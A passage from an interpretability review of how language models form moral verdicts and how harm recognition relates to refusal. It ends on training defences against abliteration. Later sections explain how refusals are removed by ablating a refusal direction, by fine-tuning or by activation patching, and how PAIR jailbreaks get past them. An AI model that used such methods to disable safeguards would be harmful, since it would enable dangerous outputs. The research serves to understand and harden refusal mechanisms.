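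To choose which attention heads to test, Liga and colleagues used an older set of 73 moral pairs. They copied the output of one head at a time from the run on the better version into the run on the worse one, and measured how much the score changed. They did the same for 32 control pairs about neutral topics such as the weather. In Llama 3.2 1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the control pairs.

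That didn't mean the model had 442 moral heads. Suppose a model has three heads, with effects of 4, 2 and 2 on a moral pair and 2, 1 and 1 on a control pair. Every head has twice the effect on the moral pair, so a test of each head would label all three moral. But the first head accounts for half the total on both pairs, and the others for a quarter each. The researchers therefore divided each head's effect by the sum over all heads:

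share of head h = |effect of h| / (sum of |effect| over all heads)

The larger effects for the moral pairs had little to do with morality. The original control pairs used different answer words from the moral pairs and ended in phrases like "is typically" rather than "is morally". When the researchers compared the moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the two sets had nearly equal average effects across all heads in Llama 3.2 1B (a ratio of 1.03, compared with 2.25 for the original controls).

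For each model, the researchers chose the ten heads with the largest difference between the older moral and control pairs, then tested those heads on the new pairs. The new pairs matter because heads tend to look more specialised on the examples used to choose them.

### The same heads for cruelty and bad manners

Within each model, the ten heads accounted for about the same share of the effect on moral pairs as on pairs about other norms. With the word "morally", the share for moral pairs divided by the share for other norms averaged 1.00 over the 14 models (97.5 percent confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio averaged 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads mattered slightly less for moral pairs. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 as no meaningful difference. Across models, the ratio ranged from 0.83 to 1.22 with the word and from 0.70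 to 1.08 without it, but the heads did not matter much more for moral pairs in any model.

The heads don't simply detect the word "morally" either. Without it, their share was still four to five times that of ten random heads. When the researchers kept the word but removed the two example sentences, the ratio rose to 1.12. Replacing "morally" with "socially" gave 1.08, so the moral word can explain little of that small excess.

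To check whether the search had picked the wrong heads, Liga and colleagues chose ten new heads using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio was 1.04 with the word and 0.99 without it. When they chose heads using pairs about other norms and tested them the opposite way, the ratios were 1.01 and 1.12. Heads chosen for morality were thus no more specialised than heads chosen for other norms.

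The heads may not even be specific to norms. They had about a fifth more of the effect on pairs about norms than on descriptive pairs, but the norm pairs were about people and the descriptive pairs were about things, so the difference may not come from judging conduct. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share of the effect on these pairs as on the norm pairs. With it, their share was about halfway between those for norms and for things. Language models rather than people checked the added pairs, but the result suggests that the circuit distinguishes good from bad, including good and bad luck.

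### Removing the heads

Liga and colleagues tested whether the model depends equally on the ten heads for both kinds of verdict, which an equal share does not show. They replaced the output of all ten heads with its average over all prompts. This removes what varies from phrase to phrase but keeps each head's typical output.

The table gives the typical loss of preference for the better version across the 14 models. The scoring method differs slightly between rows.

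| Prompt | Moral pairs | Other norms | Ten random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example sentences, phrase, "is morally" | 23% | 28% | about 1% |
| Example sentences, phrase, "is" | 18% | 21% | about 1% |
| Phrase, "is" | 24% | 22% | 3% |
| Choice between options A and B | 24% | 21% | 5–7% |

The first two rows show that in 10 of the 14 models, the ten heads mattered more for moral pairs than any of 20 random sets did. The third row shows that the heads matter even when the prompt doesn't ask for a verdict. When the prompt asked directly whether something was good or bad, the loss was 30 percent on moral pairs and 35 percent on the other pairs.

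The evidence in the last row is less convincing. The model saw both versions and chose one by its letter, so neither the prompt nor the answer contained an evaluative word. Removing the heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets in only about half of the models, and it strengthened the preference in two assistants. In at least some models, the heads may therefore contribute more to putting an evaluation into words than to preferring one action to another.

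The researchers also used 400 one-sentence scenarios from ETHICS, a benchmark of everyday moral situations written by other people. Half had been labelled acceptable, such as training a dog to shake hands, and half unacceptable, such as smothering a baby. Removing the ten heads reduced the difference in score between the two groups by 37 to 39 percent, depending on the prompt, while removing random heads reduced it by 1 to 3 percent. So the circuit is not an artefact of the researchers' own phrases. But the scenarios are not minimal pairs, and the acceptable ones may also be more pleasant to read about, so the result fits a general signal for good and bad as well as it fits a moral one.

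Even so, about four fifths of the preference remained on the moral pairs and about three fifths of the difference remained on ETHICS, so other parts of the model must carry or restore what remained. The ten heads are only the core of the circuit, and removing the ten with the largest shares instead did more damage. The surviving preference might come from many other heads that each add a little, or from self-repair of the kind described for refusals. The size of the loss doesn't show which, but a test like the one Gong and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small could.

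The ten heads directly contributed only about 2 percent of the logit difference between approving and disapproving words, so they must affect the answer mostly through later components. Those components could be a bottleneck even if the heads are replaceable.

### One direction for every verdict

Some evidence supports such a common stage. Liga and colleagues computed a direction from half of the pairs about other norms by subtracting the average hidden state on the worse versions from the average on the better ones, three quarters of the way through the model. Adding this direction made all 14 models more approving of both versions of a pair, whether the pair was moral, otherwise normative or descriptive. The change was between 40 and 240 percent of the model's original preference. Directions computed from moral pairs alone and from other norms alone had cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.94.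 In the late layers, making a phrase morally worse shifted largely the same neurons as making it worse by another norm.

As with refusals, adding a direction is an easy test to pass, and passing it does not show that every verdict ordinarily depends on that direction alone.

The researchers also looked for anything that matters only for moral verdicts, in three ways:

| What they removed | Loss of moral preference | Where it appeared |
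|---|---|---|
| A direction for moral words | 2–11% | 7 of 8 models with up to 3 billion parameters |
| SAE features that separate moral pairs from other norms | 5–10% | 4 of 10 dictionaries, without the word "morally" |
| Neurons that separate moral pairs from other norms | 5–9% | 4 Llama models, without the word "morally" |

The direction in the first row came from a method that estimates, at each layer, which words the model is moving towards. The range in that row also includes tests that replaced the direction with the one for another standard. In all three rows, the other verdicts changed less or not at all. These effects are real, because the researchers chose the features and neurons using one half of the pairs and tested their removal on the other half, and they built the direction without using the pairs. But the effects are small compared with that of the ten shared heads.

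Some of this remainder may not be moral either. The researchers wrote 23 sets of twins, which describe the same careless act with different victims. For example, driving off without fastening a child's seatbelt is a moral matter, while leaving one's own unfastened is mainly imprudent. Removing the "moral" neurons weakened both judgments about equally, so these neurons seem to respond more to the situation than to the standard it violates. The models' answers did distinguish the twins somewhat, with stronger reactions to harm to others in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt form and weaker reactions in none.

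Another direction shows the difference between recognising a moral matter and judging it. The researchers computed it by subtracting the average hidden state on pairs about other norms from the average on moral pairs. Adding this direction made every model more likely to call something a matter of morality, but it lowered evaluations of every kind, not only moral ones.

The shared circuit and the separate directions that Yu and colleagues found may be compatible, because a model can represent which concern is at stake, for example care or authority, and still compute how good or bad the act is in the same way for all concerns. Similarly, Liga and colleagues consider their results compatible with both earlier studies because those studies located moral content in directions and features, not in dedicated components.

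### Features that follow the word "morally"

Many SAE features that look moral depend on the end of the prompt. Liga and colleagues used 14 dictionaries from seven of their models. In each dictionary, they found between 37 and 222 features that would usually count as moral, because they changed more between the two versions of a moral pair than between those of a neutral pair.

On the new pairs, however, the word "morally" activated these features almost regardless of the content. When the word was present, their average activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99 percent of that on moral phrases, depending on the dictionary. For example, a phrase about a harvest followed by "is morally" activated them nearly as much as one about mocking a child. Without the word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 percent of its level with the word.

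A swap in Llama 3.2 1B shows where the mistake came from. The original moral prompts ended in "morally" and most of the neutral ones in words like "typically". Exchanging the last words exchanged the activations:

| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Activation depended on both the word's meaning and its position. In further tests, "ethically" at the end of the prompt produced about four fifths of the activation that "morally" did there, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Starting the sentence with "Morally speaking" produced hardly more activation than leaving the word out. These features mostly encode the last word of the prompt, especially a moral one.

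Earlier claims about moral components therefore need rechecking if they rest on a comparison with neutral text. Schacht and Lanquillon (2025), cited by Liga and colleagues, called neurons moral because their activity differed between moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. Those neurons could still be moral, but that control can't separate moral content from evaluation in general, or from any wording that only the moral prompts share. This objection applies less to the foundation features from Yu and colleagues, because their moral and conventional scenarios had the same format. The same problem affects research on refusal, because researchers often find refusal features by comparing harmful prompts with benign ones that differ in topic and wording.

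The models may still have moral features despite this result. The dictionaries reconstructed each prompt fairly well but missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair. With the word "morally" present, 13 of the 14 dictionaries were on average worse at predicting that change than a guess of no change. Comparing moral pairs directly with other norms also revealed some features that follow content. With the word present, more features separated moral pairs from other norms than separated one group of norms from another in 12 of the 14 dictionaries. Without it, this was true in only three. Part of the reason may be that "morally" fits moral phrases best, since "socially" made etiquette pairs stand out in a similar way in five dictionaries.

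### Readable in any ten heads

The models have information about which standard applies. After five examples, they completed "is a matter of" with a word for the right standard, such as "manners" or "safety", for 81 to 92 percent of the phrases. Guessing among the five standards would give 20 percent.

The researchers also trained a probe to identify the standard from what the ten shared heads add to the hidden state, using prompts without the word "morally". It was right 83 percent of the time in the median model, and so was a probe on ten random heads. Information about the standard is therefore spread widely through the model. Removing ten random heads reduced the preference by only about 1 percent, however, so influence on the verdict is much more concentrated.

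Some of this information could just be about topic, because phrases about parties are more likely to concern etiquette. But a probe trained on the main pairs picked out the moral twin from the models' hidden states 90 percent of the time, even though the two phrases were nearly identical, which makes that explanation less likely.

The small effect of removing the direction for moral words is also hard to interpret, because the researchers removed the direction at one layer and one token, while heads throughout the model carried the same information. The loss of 2 to 11 percent may mean that verdicts hardly depend on which standard applies, or that other copies of the information made up for the one removed.

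## From recognising harm to refusing

Refusals show a similar gap between what researchers can read from a model and what affects its output. A model's hidden states can indicate that a request is harmful even when the model answers it. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that, of 200 harmful prompts, 62 got a harmful answer even though a probe at layer 20 had flagged them as dangerous.

If recognising harm and refusing are separate steps, one may be more redundant than the other. For example, a model could have many signals for harm but only one way of turning them into a refusal.

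### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for the two steps at the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template, just before the answer begins. They had noticed that chat models refuse harmful requests much less often when the template's closing tokens are missing, even though the models have read the whole request, so something that matters for refusing must happen at those tokens.

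They then compared the hidden states of harmful and harmless requests, splitting each kind by whether the model refused or accepted them. At the end of the request, the hidden states grouped by harmfulness, so accepted harmful requests resembled refused harmful ones, and wrongly refused harmless requests resembled accepted harmless ones. At the end of the template, they grouped by the model's behaviour instead, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones.

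A difference in means at the first token gives what they call the harmfulness direction, and the difference at the second gives the refusal direction. The cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. However, in *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the similarity depends on the layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are most alike around layer 12 and separate in the late layers.

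Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction to a model's hidden states makes it refuse harmless requests, so the researchers couldn't tell the two apart with ordinary steering. They needed a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead the model to respond with opposite words.

### The reply inversion test

After each request, they appended a question asking whether it could cause harm, to which the model should reply "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that sounds like a refusal. Zhao and colleagues give these examples:

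| Request | Steering | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | none | No |
| Make a cake | harmfulness direction added | Certainly |
| Make a cake | refusal direction added | No |
| Make a bomb | none | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | harmfulness direction subtracted | No |
| Make a bomb | refusal direction added | No |

The second row is the best evidence that the harmfulness direction is more than another way to cause refusals. If it only promoted refusal words, the model would have kept outputting "No".

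The third row is weaker evidence for the other half of the claim, that the refusal direction does not change the model's judgment of harm. The last row shows that this direction promotes words like "No", so the model would have replied "No" whether or not its judgment had changed. In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, one of the researchers expected that without the two prescribed replies, results would be mixed and the steered model would sometimes decline to answer. Prescribing neutral replies such as "A" and "B" would be a better test.

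The effect also varies between models. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson reports that adding a harm direction reversed 33 percent of such judgments in Qwen 2.5 14B. It reversed 23 percent in Llama 3.1 8B, but it reversed none in a repeat experiment that matched the size of the push and compared it with random directions.

### Recognition without refusal

Several results suggest that a model can recognise harm without being able to refuse. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model to accept harmful requests, its internal judgment of harm hardly changed. A classifier built on that judgment could therefore still flag requests that the model no longer refused. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the classifier also correctly classified 75 percent of jailbreak prompts that had persuaded Qwen2 to answer, compared with 17.8 percent for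 Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, separated harmful from harmless requests with a single direction in each of 12 models. The 12 included base models, which had never had refusal training, and abliterated models, which had lost the effects of that training.

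A probe that succeeds on a base model may not show that the model recognises harm, because it may have detected little more than talk of weapons and drugs. The reply inversion test is better evidence, at least for the models where it works, because in those models the direction changes an explicit judgment about the same request.

### What post-training changes

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 base models with their instruct versions, which were trained further to act as assistants. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters. At every layer, the attention heads and the MLP each add an update to the hidden state. The researchers tested whether a probe could detect from each update if the request was harmful, and whether adding the update made the model more inclined to refuse.

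For the second question they converted the hidden state h directly into logits, as if the model stopped at that point, and computed

R(h) = log Σ exp(logits of refusal words) − log Σ exp(logits of compliance words)

The amount of refusal that a component "writes" is R after its update minus R before it. With one refusal word and one compliance word, R is the difference between their logits. Suppose that, on harmful requests, an MLP raises the logit of "Sorry" from 2 to 4 and leaves the logit of "Sure" at 1. R rises from 1 to 3, so the MLP writes 2. If it writes 0.5 on harmless requests, its harm-selective writing is 1.5.

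Probes read harm better from attention updates than from MLP updates in all 36 models, most clearly in the early layers. Post-training did not systematically improve these readings, but harm-selective writing by MLPs increased in all 18 pairs of base and instruct models, and that by attention increased in 12. The increase also favoured refusal words, which the MLPs wrote 1.1 times as strongly as matched sets of unrelated words in the base models and 4.2 times as strongly in the instruct models.

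Most of the growth was near the output. In the base models, the last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23 percent of the MLPs' positive harm-selective writing, close to the 25 percent that an even spread across layers would give. In the instruct models it supplied 64 percent.

Some concentration in late layers is expected because this score counts only what already looks like a refusal word. It doesn't count an abstract signal that an early component adds and later layers convert into "Sorry". This limitation can't explain the rise from 23 to 64 percent, since the researchers scored both versions the same way. The prompt format might explain part of the rise, because the instruct models received their chat template and the base models did not. In six pairs that the researchers also tested with identical input, the MLPs' writing still grew, but its distribution over the layers varied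 between models.

These results fit the earlier finding by Zhou and colleagues that a chat model stays almost as safe when its attention weights are reset to their values from before refusal training. They also fit *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026), which reports that a multilingual model detects harm in its middle layers and writes the refusal in later layers, along a different direction.

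### Refusal as the answer starts

Weng and colleagues followed both measures through the chain of thought in six reasoning models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series. Probes could detect harm at every point sampled, though somewhat less well in the middle of the reasoning than at either end. The MLPs' refusal writing stayed weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped to a median of 16.8 just before the first word of the answer. With reasoning switched off, it reached 13.9 at the same point.

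The jump more likely marks the point where the model puts a decision into words than the point where it reaches one. In the middle of a chain of thought the next word is rarely "Sorry", so a score based on such words will be low there whatever the model is going to do. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that answers following the same chain of thought mostly agree, which suggests that the reasoning often settles the decision before the answer starts.

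A model that has begun to answer tends to continue. Chua and colleagues measured hidden states over the first 32 tokens of answers to successful jailbreaks. For two of the three kinds of jailbreak they studied, the signals for both harm and refusal were strong over those tokens, about as strong as in other harmful answers, but the model kept answering.

### Blocking the path from attention to MLPs

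Readings from different components don't show that one feeds the other. To test for such a link, Weng and colleagues copied attention updates from a harmful request's run into a harmless one's, at a few middle layers and only at the token before the answer. This usually raised the refusal score. They then repeated the patch while holding a few later MLPs at their outputs from the unmodified run. If, for example, the patch raises the score by 10 on its own but by only 3 with those MLPs held fixed, the MLPs account for 70 percent of the effect. They also copied harmless updates into harmful runs, and tried holding randomly chosen later MLPs fixed.

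| Model | Direction of the patch | Selected MLPs held | Random MLPs held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
| Gemma 4 12B | harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma 4 12B | harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

In a separate comparison on new prompts, holding attention updates fixed at the same late layers removed at most 19 percent of the effect, and in two of the three models strengthened it. So late MLPs carry much of what the middle attention layers contribute. In Qwen3.5 9B, however, the selected MLPs accounted for only 19 and 11 percent, so most of the effect took some other path.

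The random MLPs did surprisingly well, especially in Gemma. The two sets' shares of the effect add up to 171 percent, so they can't be separate. Either the sets had layers in common or some later MLPs respond to the output of earlier ones. Both possibilities suggest a path that runs through many MLPs in turn and can be broken at any of several places.

Copying harmful updates into Gemma raised the number of harmless requests it refused from 14 to 58 out of 100, and holding the selected MLPs fixed brought this back to 16. But copying harmless updates into its harmful runs raised the number of harmful requests it answered only from 4 to 22. For most harmful requests, enough evidence of harm apparently still arrived from other layers or through other tokens for the model to refuse.

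With reasoning switched on, the same patches hardly changed the answers. Qwen3 8B, for example, refused 9 harmless requests instead of 7. The written reasoning may have kept the original decision in place, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

### Does refusing depend on moral judgment?

A model would also judge some harmful requests to be wrong, so refusal might draw on the same signals as moral judgment. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* compares the two, mainly in OLMo-3 7B, an open model whose developers also released versions from various stages of training.

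The moral directions in that model, computed from moral and neutral text, had almost reached their final form by the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training left them unchanged. The refusal direction, however, was mostly new. Its cosine similarity with the base model's direction, computed from the same contrast between harmful and harmless requests, was only 0.155. This is compatible with Arditi and colleagues' finding that base models already separate harmful from harmless prompts along the chat models' refusal direction, because a direction can separate two groups fairly well without being close to the one that separates them best.

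At the token just before the answer, OLMo-3's refusal direction had a cosine of 0.10 with a direction that separates approving from disapproving moral judgments. This near-orthogonality is weak evidence that the two are unrelated. Hidden states at that token vary along only about 15 effective dimensions, so unrelated directions can reach a cosine of 0.41 by chance, and the measurement would have missed a moderate overlap.

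Removing the refusal direction cut OLMo-3's refusal rate from 25 percent to zero but hardly changed its accuracy at moral judgments (0.73 against 0.75). The model can evidently judge acts without the direction it needs to refuse.

To find out what refusal does depend on, Reblitz-Richardson wrote pairs of "twin" requests with similar wording, such as one for help embezzling an employer's money and one for help keeping honest records. He copied the model's internal activity from its run on one twin into its run on the other, and measured how far this moved the model towards refusing and towards a different moral judgment. Then he copied only the part of that activity along a set of moral directions, adding more directions to the set step by step. The table shows how much of the full effect each partial copy reproduced across 42 pairs.

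| Moral directions copied | 1 | 3 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on moral judgment | 5% | 46% | 59% | 66% |
| Effect on refusal | 3% | 27% | 22% | 24% |

Moral judgment kept changing as the set grew, but refusal stopped changing at about a quarter. A single harm direction reproduced 33 percent of the effect on refusal, so the moral directions seem to affect refusal only as far as they overlap with harm. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on a narrow harm signal and not on most of the moral content used in judgment.

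The second half of that conclusion has better support than the first. If one harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, something else produces most of it. The twins also differ in wording and subject, and a model may have more specific signals for theft or poison that one general direction misses. Refusal may therefore have a broad input even if it uses little of the moral content. The sample is also small. The 95 percent interval for the estimated contrast between the two curves included zero, although refusal's own interval at 16 directions (13 to 41 percent) stayed well below the figure for judgment.

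Other models behave differently. In Llama 3.1 8B, the moral directions reproduced 85 percent of the effect on refusal and 79 percent of the effect on judgment, compared with 59 percent for the harm direction alone. Removing refusal also lowered Llama's accuracy at moral judgments from 0.75 to 0.60, while removing random directions left it at 0.75. This suggests that refusal and moral judgment share something in that model. Reblitz-Richardson made this comparison at layer 12, but could have chosen other layers.

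Qwen 2.5 7B fell in between, and 19 pairs of twins were too few to settle whether its refusals use broad moral content. The evidence for GPT-OSS-20B is only correlational. Its refusal direction was more similar to the harm direction than to the remaining moral content, but the copying experiment was not run on this model. The claim that refusal largely bypasses moral judgment therefore has causal support in one model and a clear exception in another.

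None of these tests shows whether refusals use the shared signal for good and bad that Liga and colleagues found, because the moral directions came from a comparison with neutral text.

### Harm features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a more detailed account of the steps before a refusal in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which studies Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a stand-in for the model's MLPs with 30 million features, most of them inactive at any moment. For a given prompt, they could then draw an attribution graph, a map of which active features influenced which others in producing the next word. They tested parts of these graphs by suppressing features in the real model.

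When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, features for bombs and weapons combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which activate more general ones for harmful requests and for refusals. The general features raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of Haiku's refusals.

The features for particular dangers were active mostly on ordinary text, such as a passage about hacking. The general features responded to many kinds of harmful request, mostly in conversations between a user and an assistant. Feature dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns many separate kinds of harm in pretraining and that fine-tuning connects them to general harmful-request features. Weng and colleagues reached a similar view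 using a different method.

At the general stage, however, several dozen features consistently influenced refusals across 200 harmful prompts, and they fell loosely into several groups. Lindsey and colleagues take this to mean that the mechanism is more complicated than one linear classifier.

In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Chen and Lindsey (2025) found a second way into the general stage. Haiku refused a prompt that spelled out the word "bomb" letter by letter, but the features for making a bomb played no visible part in the graph. This implied that the verb did not matter, and Haiku also refused to explain how to *detect* a bomb when the word was spelled that way. They could not identify what triggered this refusal, because most of the input to the harmful-request features came from the part of the model that their stand-in fails to reproduce. They present the result as preliminary,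 but it is an example of two different causes leading to nearly the same refusal.

The graphs gave Lindsey and colleagues a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples are the successes. The graphs also treat the attention patterns as fixed, so they can't show why a head brought in one piece of information and not another.

### Features upstream of refusal

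Smaller open models show a similar order. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a short study of Gemma 2 2B, measured how sensitive the refusal direction at layer 15 is to small changes at layer 5, then looked for SAE features that point the same way as the most effective change. It used three harmless prompts that seemed borderline. For a request about hugging someone, the top features concerned sexual content and domination. For one about testing a new bacterium, they included death and infectious disease. For one about getting a client to pay, they included scams and fakes. Adding one of these features made Gemma refuse and usually give a matching reason. On the hugging prompt, features for greetings and farewells pushed against refusal.

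Without intervention, Gemma answered all three prompts, so the study found features that could trigger a refusal, not features that had caused one. The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B refuse harmful requests. They selected sparse autoencoder features for each of seven kinds of harm, then separated the features common to all seven from those specific to some. Suppressing the common features (7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama) ended more refusals than suppressing the specific ones, even those for the same kind of harm as the request. In Llama, suppressing the specific features alone had little effect.

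They also suppressed upstream harm features, which reduced the activity of downstream refusal features by about half (48 percent in Gemma and 51 percent in Llama). Suppressing random features reduced it by 5 and 19 percent, respectively. Harm features therefore help activate refusal features. The remaining activity must have had other sources, perhaps harm features that the search missed because it considered only features aligned with the refusal direction.

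### How narrow is the route to refusal?

Together these studies suggest that a model has many ways to recognise harm but few ways to turn that recognition into a refusal. If so, improving recognition offers limited protection. Suppose a model's hidden states register harm in 99 of 100 harmful requests and the model refuses 90 percent of those, or about 89. Recognising harm in all 100 would add about one refusal, while refusing every request it already recognises as harmful would add about ten.

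The best support for this view is that researchers can remove a model's refusals while leaving its recognition of harm in place. Zhao and colleagues did this by fine-tuning, and Llorente-Saguer's abliterated models show the same thing. None of these studies reports the opposite case, a model that can no longer tell that requests are harmful but still refuses them reliably.

Many components help turn the recognition of harm into a refusal, although intervening on one direction is often enough to disrupt the process, and much depends on the moment when the answer starts. In OLMo-3, the most important attention head supplied only 12 percent of the refusal-specific signal at the last token before the answer, and it took 67 heads to supply 80 percent. That would explain why Kwon could remove single heads without ending refusals. MLPs contributed 38 percent of what reached that token, which seems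 low compared with the results from Weng and colleagues. The two studies probably measured different stages, with heads bringing the signal to the last token by the middle of the network and late MLPs turning it into words.

Some jailbreaks do not fit this account well. In PAIR, one model keeps rewording a harmful request until another answers it. Chua and colleagues found that successful PAIR prompts activated Llama's refusal direction before the answer and suppressed its harmfulness direction. If refusal depended only on the refusal direction, the model should have refused. Weng and colleagues report nearly the reverse for PAIR, with fairly strong recognition of harm and weak refusal writing. They used other models and scored words instead of a direction, so both results may be right. If both are, at least one of the measures predicts the model's behaviour poorly.

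Wollschläger and colleagues used optimisation to find several independent directions, which are the main evidence for more than one route. However, these directions could all feed into one late stage, as the specific features in Haiku do. The larger Qwen3 models are harder to explain this way, since removing five directions left most of the 14B model's refusals intact.

To refute the narrow-route view, an experiment would have to show that recognising harm still leads the model to refuse when the shared stage is disabled. Researchers could hold the late MLPs at their values for harmless requests, use probes to check that earlier layers still represent the harm, and measure how strongly the model still tends to refuse. If a single route carries every refusal, this tendency should fall for all kinds of harm. There is more than one route if the tendency collapses for fraud, for example, but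 stays high for weapons.

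## Training experiments that concentrate or spread refusal

If a model's refusals depend on only a few internal signals, training may be the reason. Refusal training uses many similar answers, often opening with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot", and this repetition may teach a model to rely on one signal for all refusals. Researchers have tried to make refusal harder to disable by varying the refusals used in training, training models to refuse while the refusal direction is missing, and disguising the direction so that attackers can't find it. Many of the resulting models keep refusing after an ablation, but a model can do that without having gained a backup mechanism.

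### One opening word, one shared push

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looks for the cause in the first word of the answer. A model computes each word's logit by comparing its last hidden state with a vector for that word. When it trains on a refusal that starts with word r, the training step pushes this hidden state along

w_r − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

w_r is the vector for r, and the bracketed term is the average of all the words' vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently assigns them. If every refusal starts with the same word, every push contains the same w_r, so the pushes for bomb requests and fraud requests point in similar directions.

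Stable rank measures this kind of concentration. Put one vector in each row of a matrix M and compute

stable rank = ‖M‖_F² / ‖M‖₂²

The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm. The squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the squared spectral norm is the largest part of that sum that any single direction can account for. If the rows are (1, 1) and (1, 1), the sum of squares is 4 and the direction (1/√2, 1/√2) accounts for all of it, so the stable rank is 4/4 = 1. If the rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 2 but no direction accounts for more than 1, so the stable rank is 2/1 = 2.

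These rows are the harmful prompts from the earlier example with two numbers. The first matrix contains two copies of the signal but has a stable rank of 1, because stable rank measures how much the copies vary together, not how many there are. It can also rise for reasons unrelated to refusal, for example if prompts differ more in topic.

Labunets proves a formula for the stable rank of the first words of the training refusals. Each refusal is a row with a 1 in the column for its first word and 0 elsewhere. For N refusals, the sum of squares is N, and the most that one direction can account for is the count of the most common first word. The stable rank is the first number divided by the second, which equals one divided by that word's frequency. If every refusal begins "I'm sorry", the stable rank is 1. If half begin with "I", it is 2, regardless of how the others begin.

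In OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, a single training step towards a refusal moved the middle-layer hidden states along the refusal direction. A step towards harmful answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. Across 60 prompts, both the training-induced changes and the differences between harmful prompts and the average benign prompt had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3. Beyond the average movement, the changes only partly matched those differences.

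Ablation removed far fewer refusals from the version of OLMo fine-tuned only on example conversations than from versions from later training stages, although their refusal directions and stable ranks were similar. Something other than concentration must also affect how easily ablation removes refusals.

### Varying the opening words

To test this more directly, Labunets trained copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions. Each copy's training refusals used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening words, spread as evenly as possible across the questions. The formula gives these targets stable ranks of 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13. For each copy, Labunets then took the first checkpoint that refused at least 60 percent of the questions and ablated one difference-in-means direction.

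Copies trained on more varied openings had a higher stable rank in their hidden states and lost fewer refusals under ablation. The largest loss during training was 22 refusals on 40 questions (55 percentage points) with 8 openings and 15 refusals (37.5 points) with 16. The amount of training may explain part of this difference, because the copies needed different numbers of steps to reach 60 percent and ablation had its largest effect within a narrow window of training.

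Labunets adapted the test to the defence in one respect, by computing the direction from the trained copy and the same questions used for testing, which favours the attacker. But Labunets removed only one direction at a time. If 16 openings spread refusal over several directions, removing several at once might still end it. The experiment also didn't measure general ability or over-refusal, so we don't know whether the defence made either worse.

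### Refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) changed the whole text of the refusal. They trained three chat models on 4,289 harmful requests, each paired with a response that contained a neutral overview of the topic, an explicit refusal and a short ethical explanation. The training data also included 5,711 ordinary requests with helpful answers. The table shows how often the models refused after ablation, and the trained models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

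| Model | Refusals after ablation, original | Refusals after ablation, trained | MMLU of trained model, before and after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6, 54.4 |

The training itself lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. The researchers recomputed candidate directions on each trained model and chose the most damaging one that left at least 70 percent of answers coherent. They did not measure over-refusal.

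Extended refusals open with the topic, so their first words vary, as Labunets would recommend, but the refusal also comes later. The candidate directions came from the prompt, before the answer begins. Because the answer starts with a neutral overview, whether the model will refuse or help may not be determined until a paragraph later. A single signal that appears then would survive this ablation as well as a spread-out one would.

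Abu Shairah and colleagues explain the result by the distance between the average final hidden states for harmful and harmless prompts, which ablation shrank less in the trained models. Their numbers for Llama 2 make this explanation doubtful. After ablation, the distance was 83 in the original model and 61 in the trained model, yet the trained model refused far more often. Distances in two different models are not strictly comparable, but the distance clearly doesn't determine whether a model refuses.

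They also compared the trained models with the originals, not with copies trained on short refusals of the same requests. That control matters because extra refusal training can help by itself.

### Practising refusal without the direction

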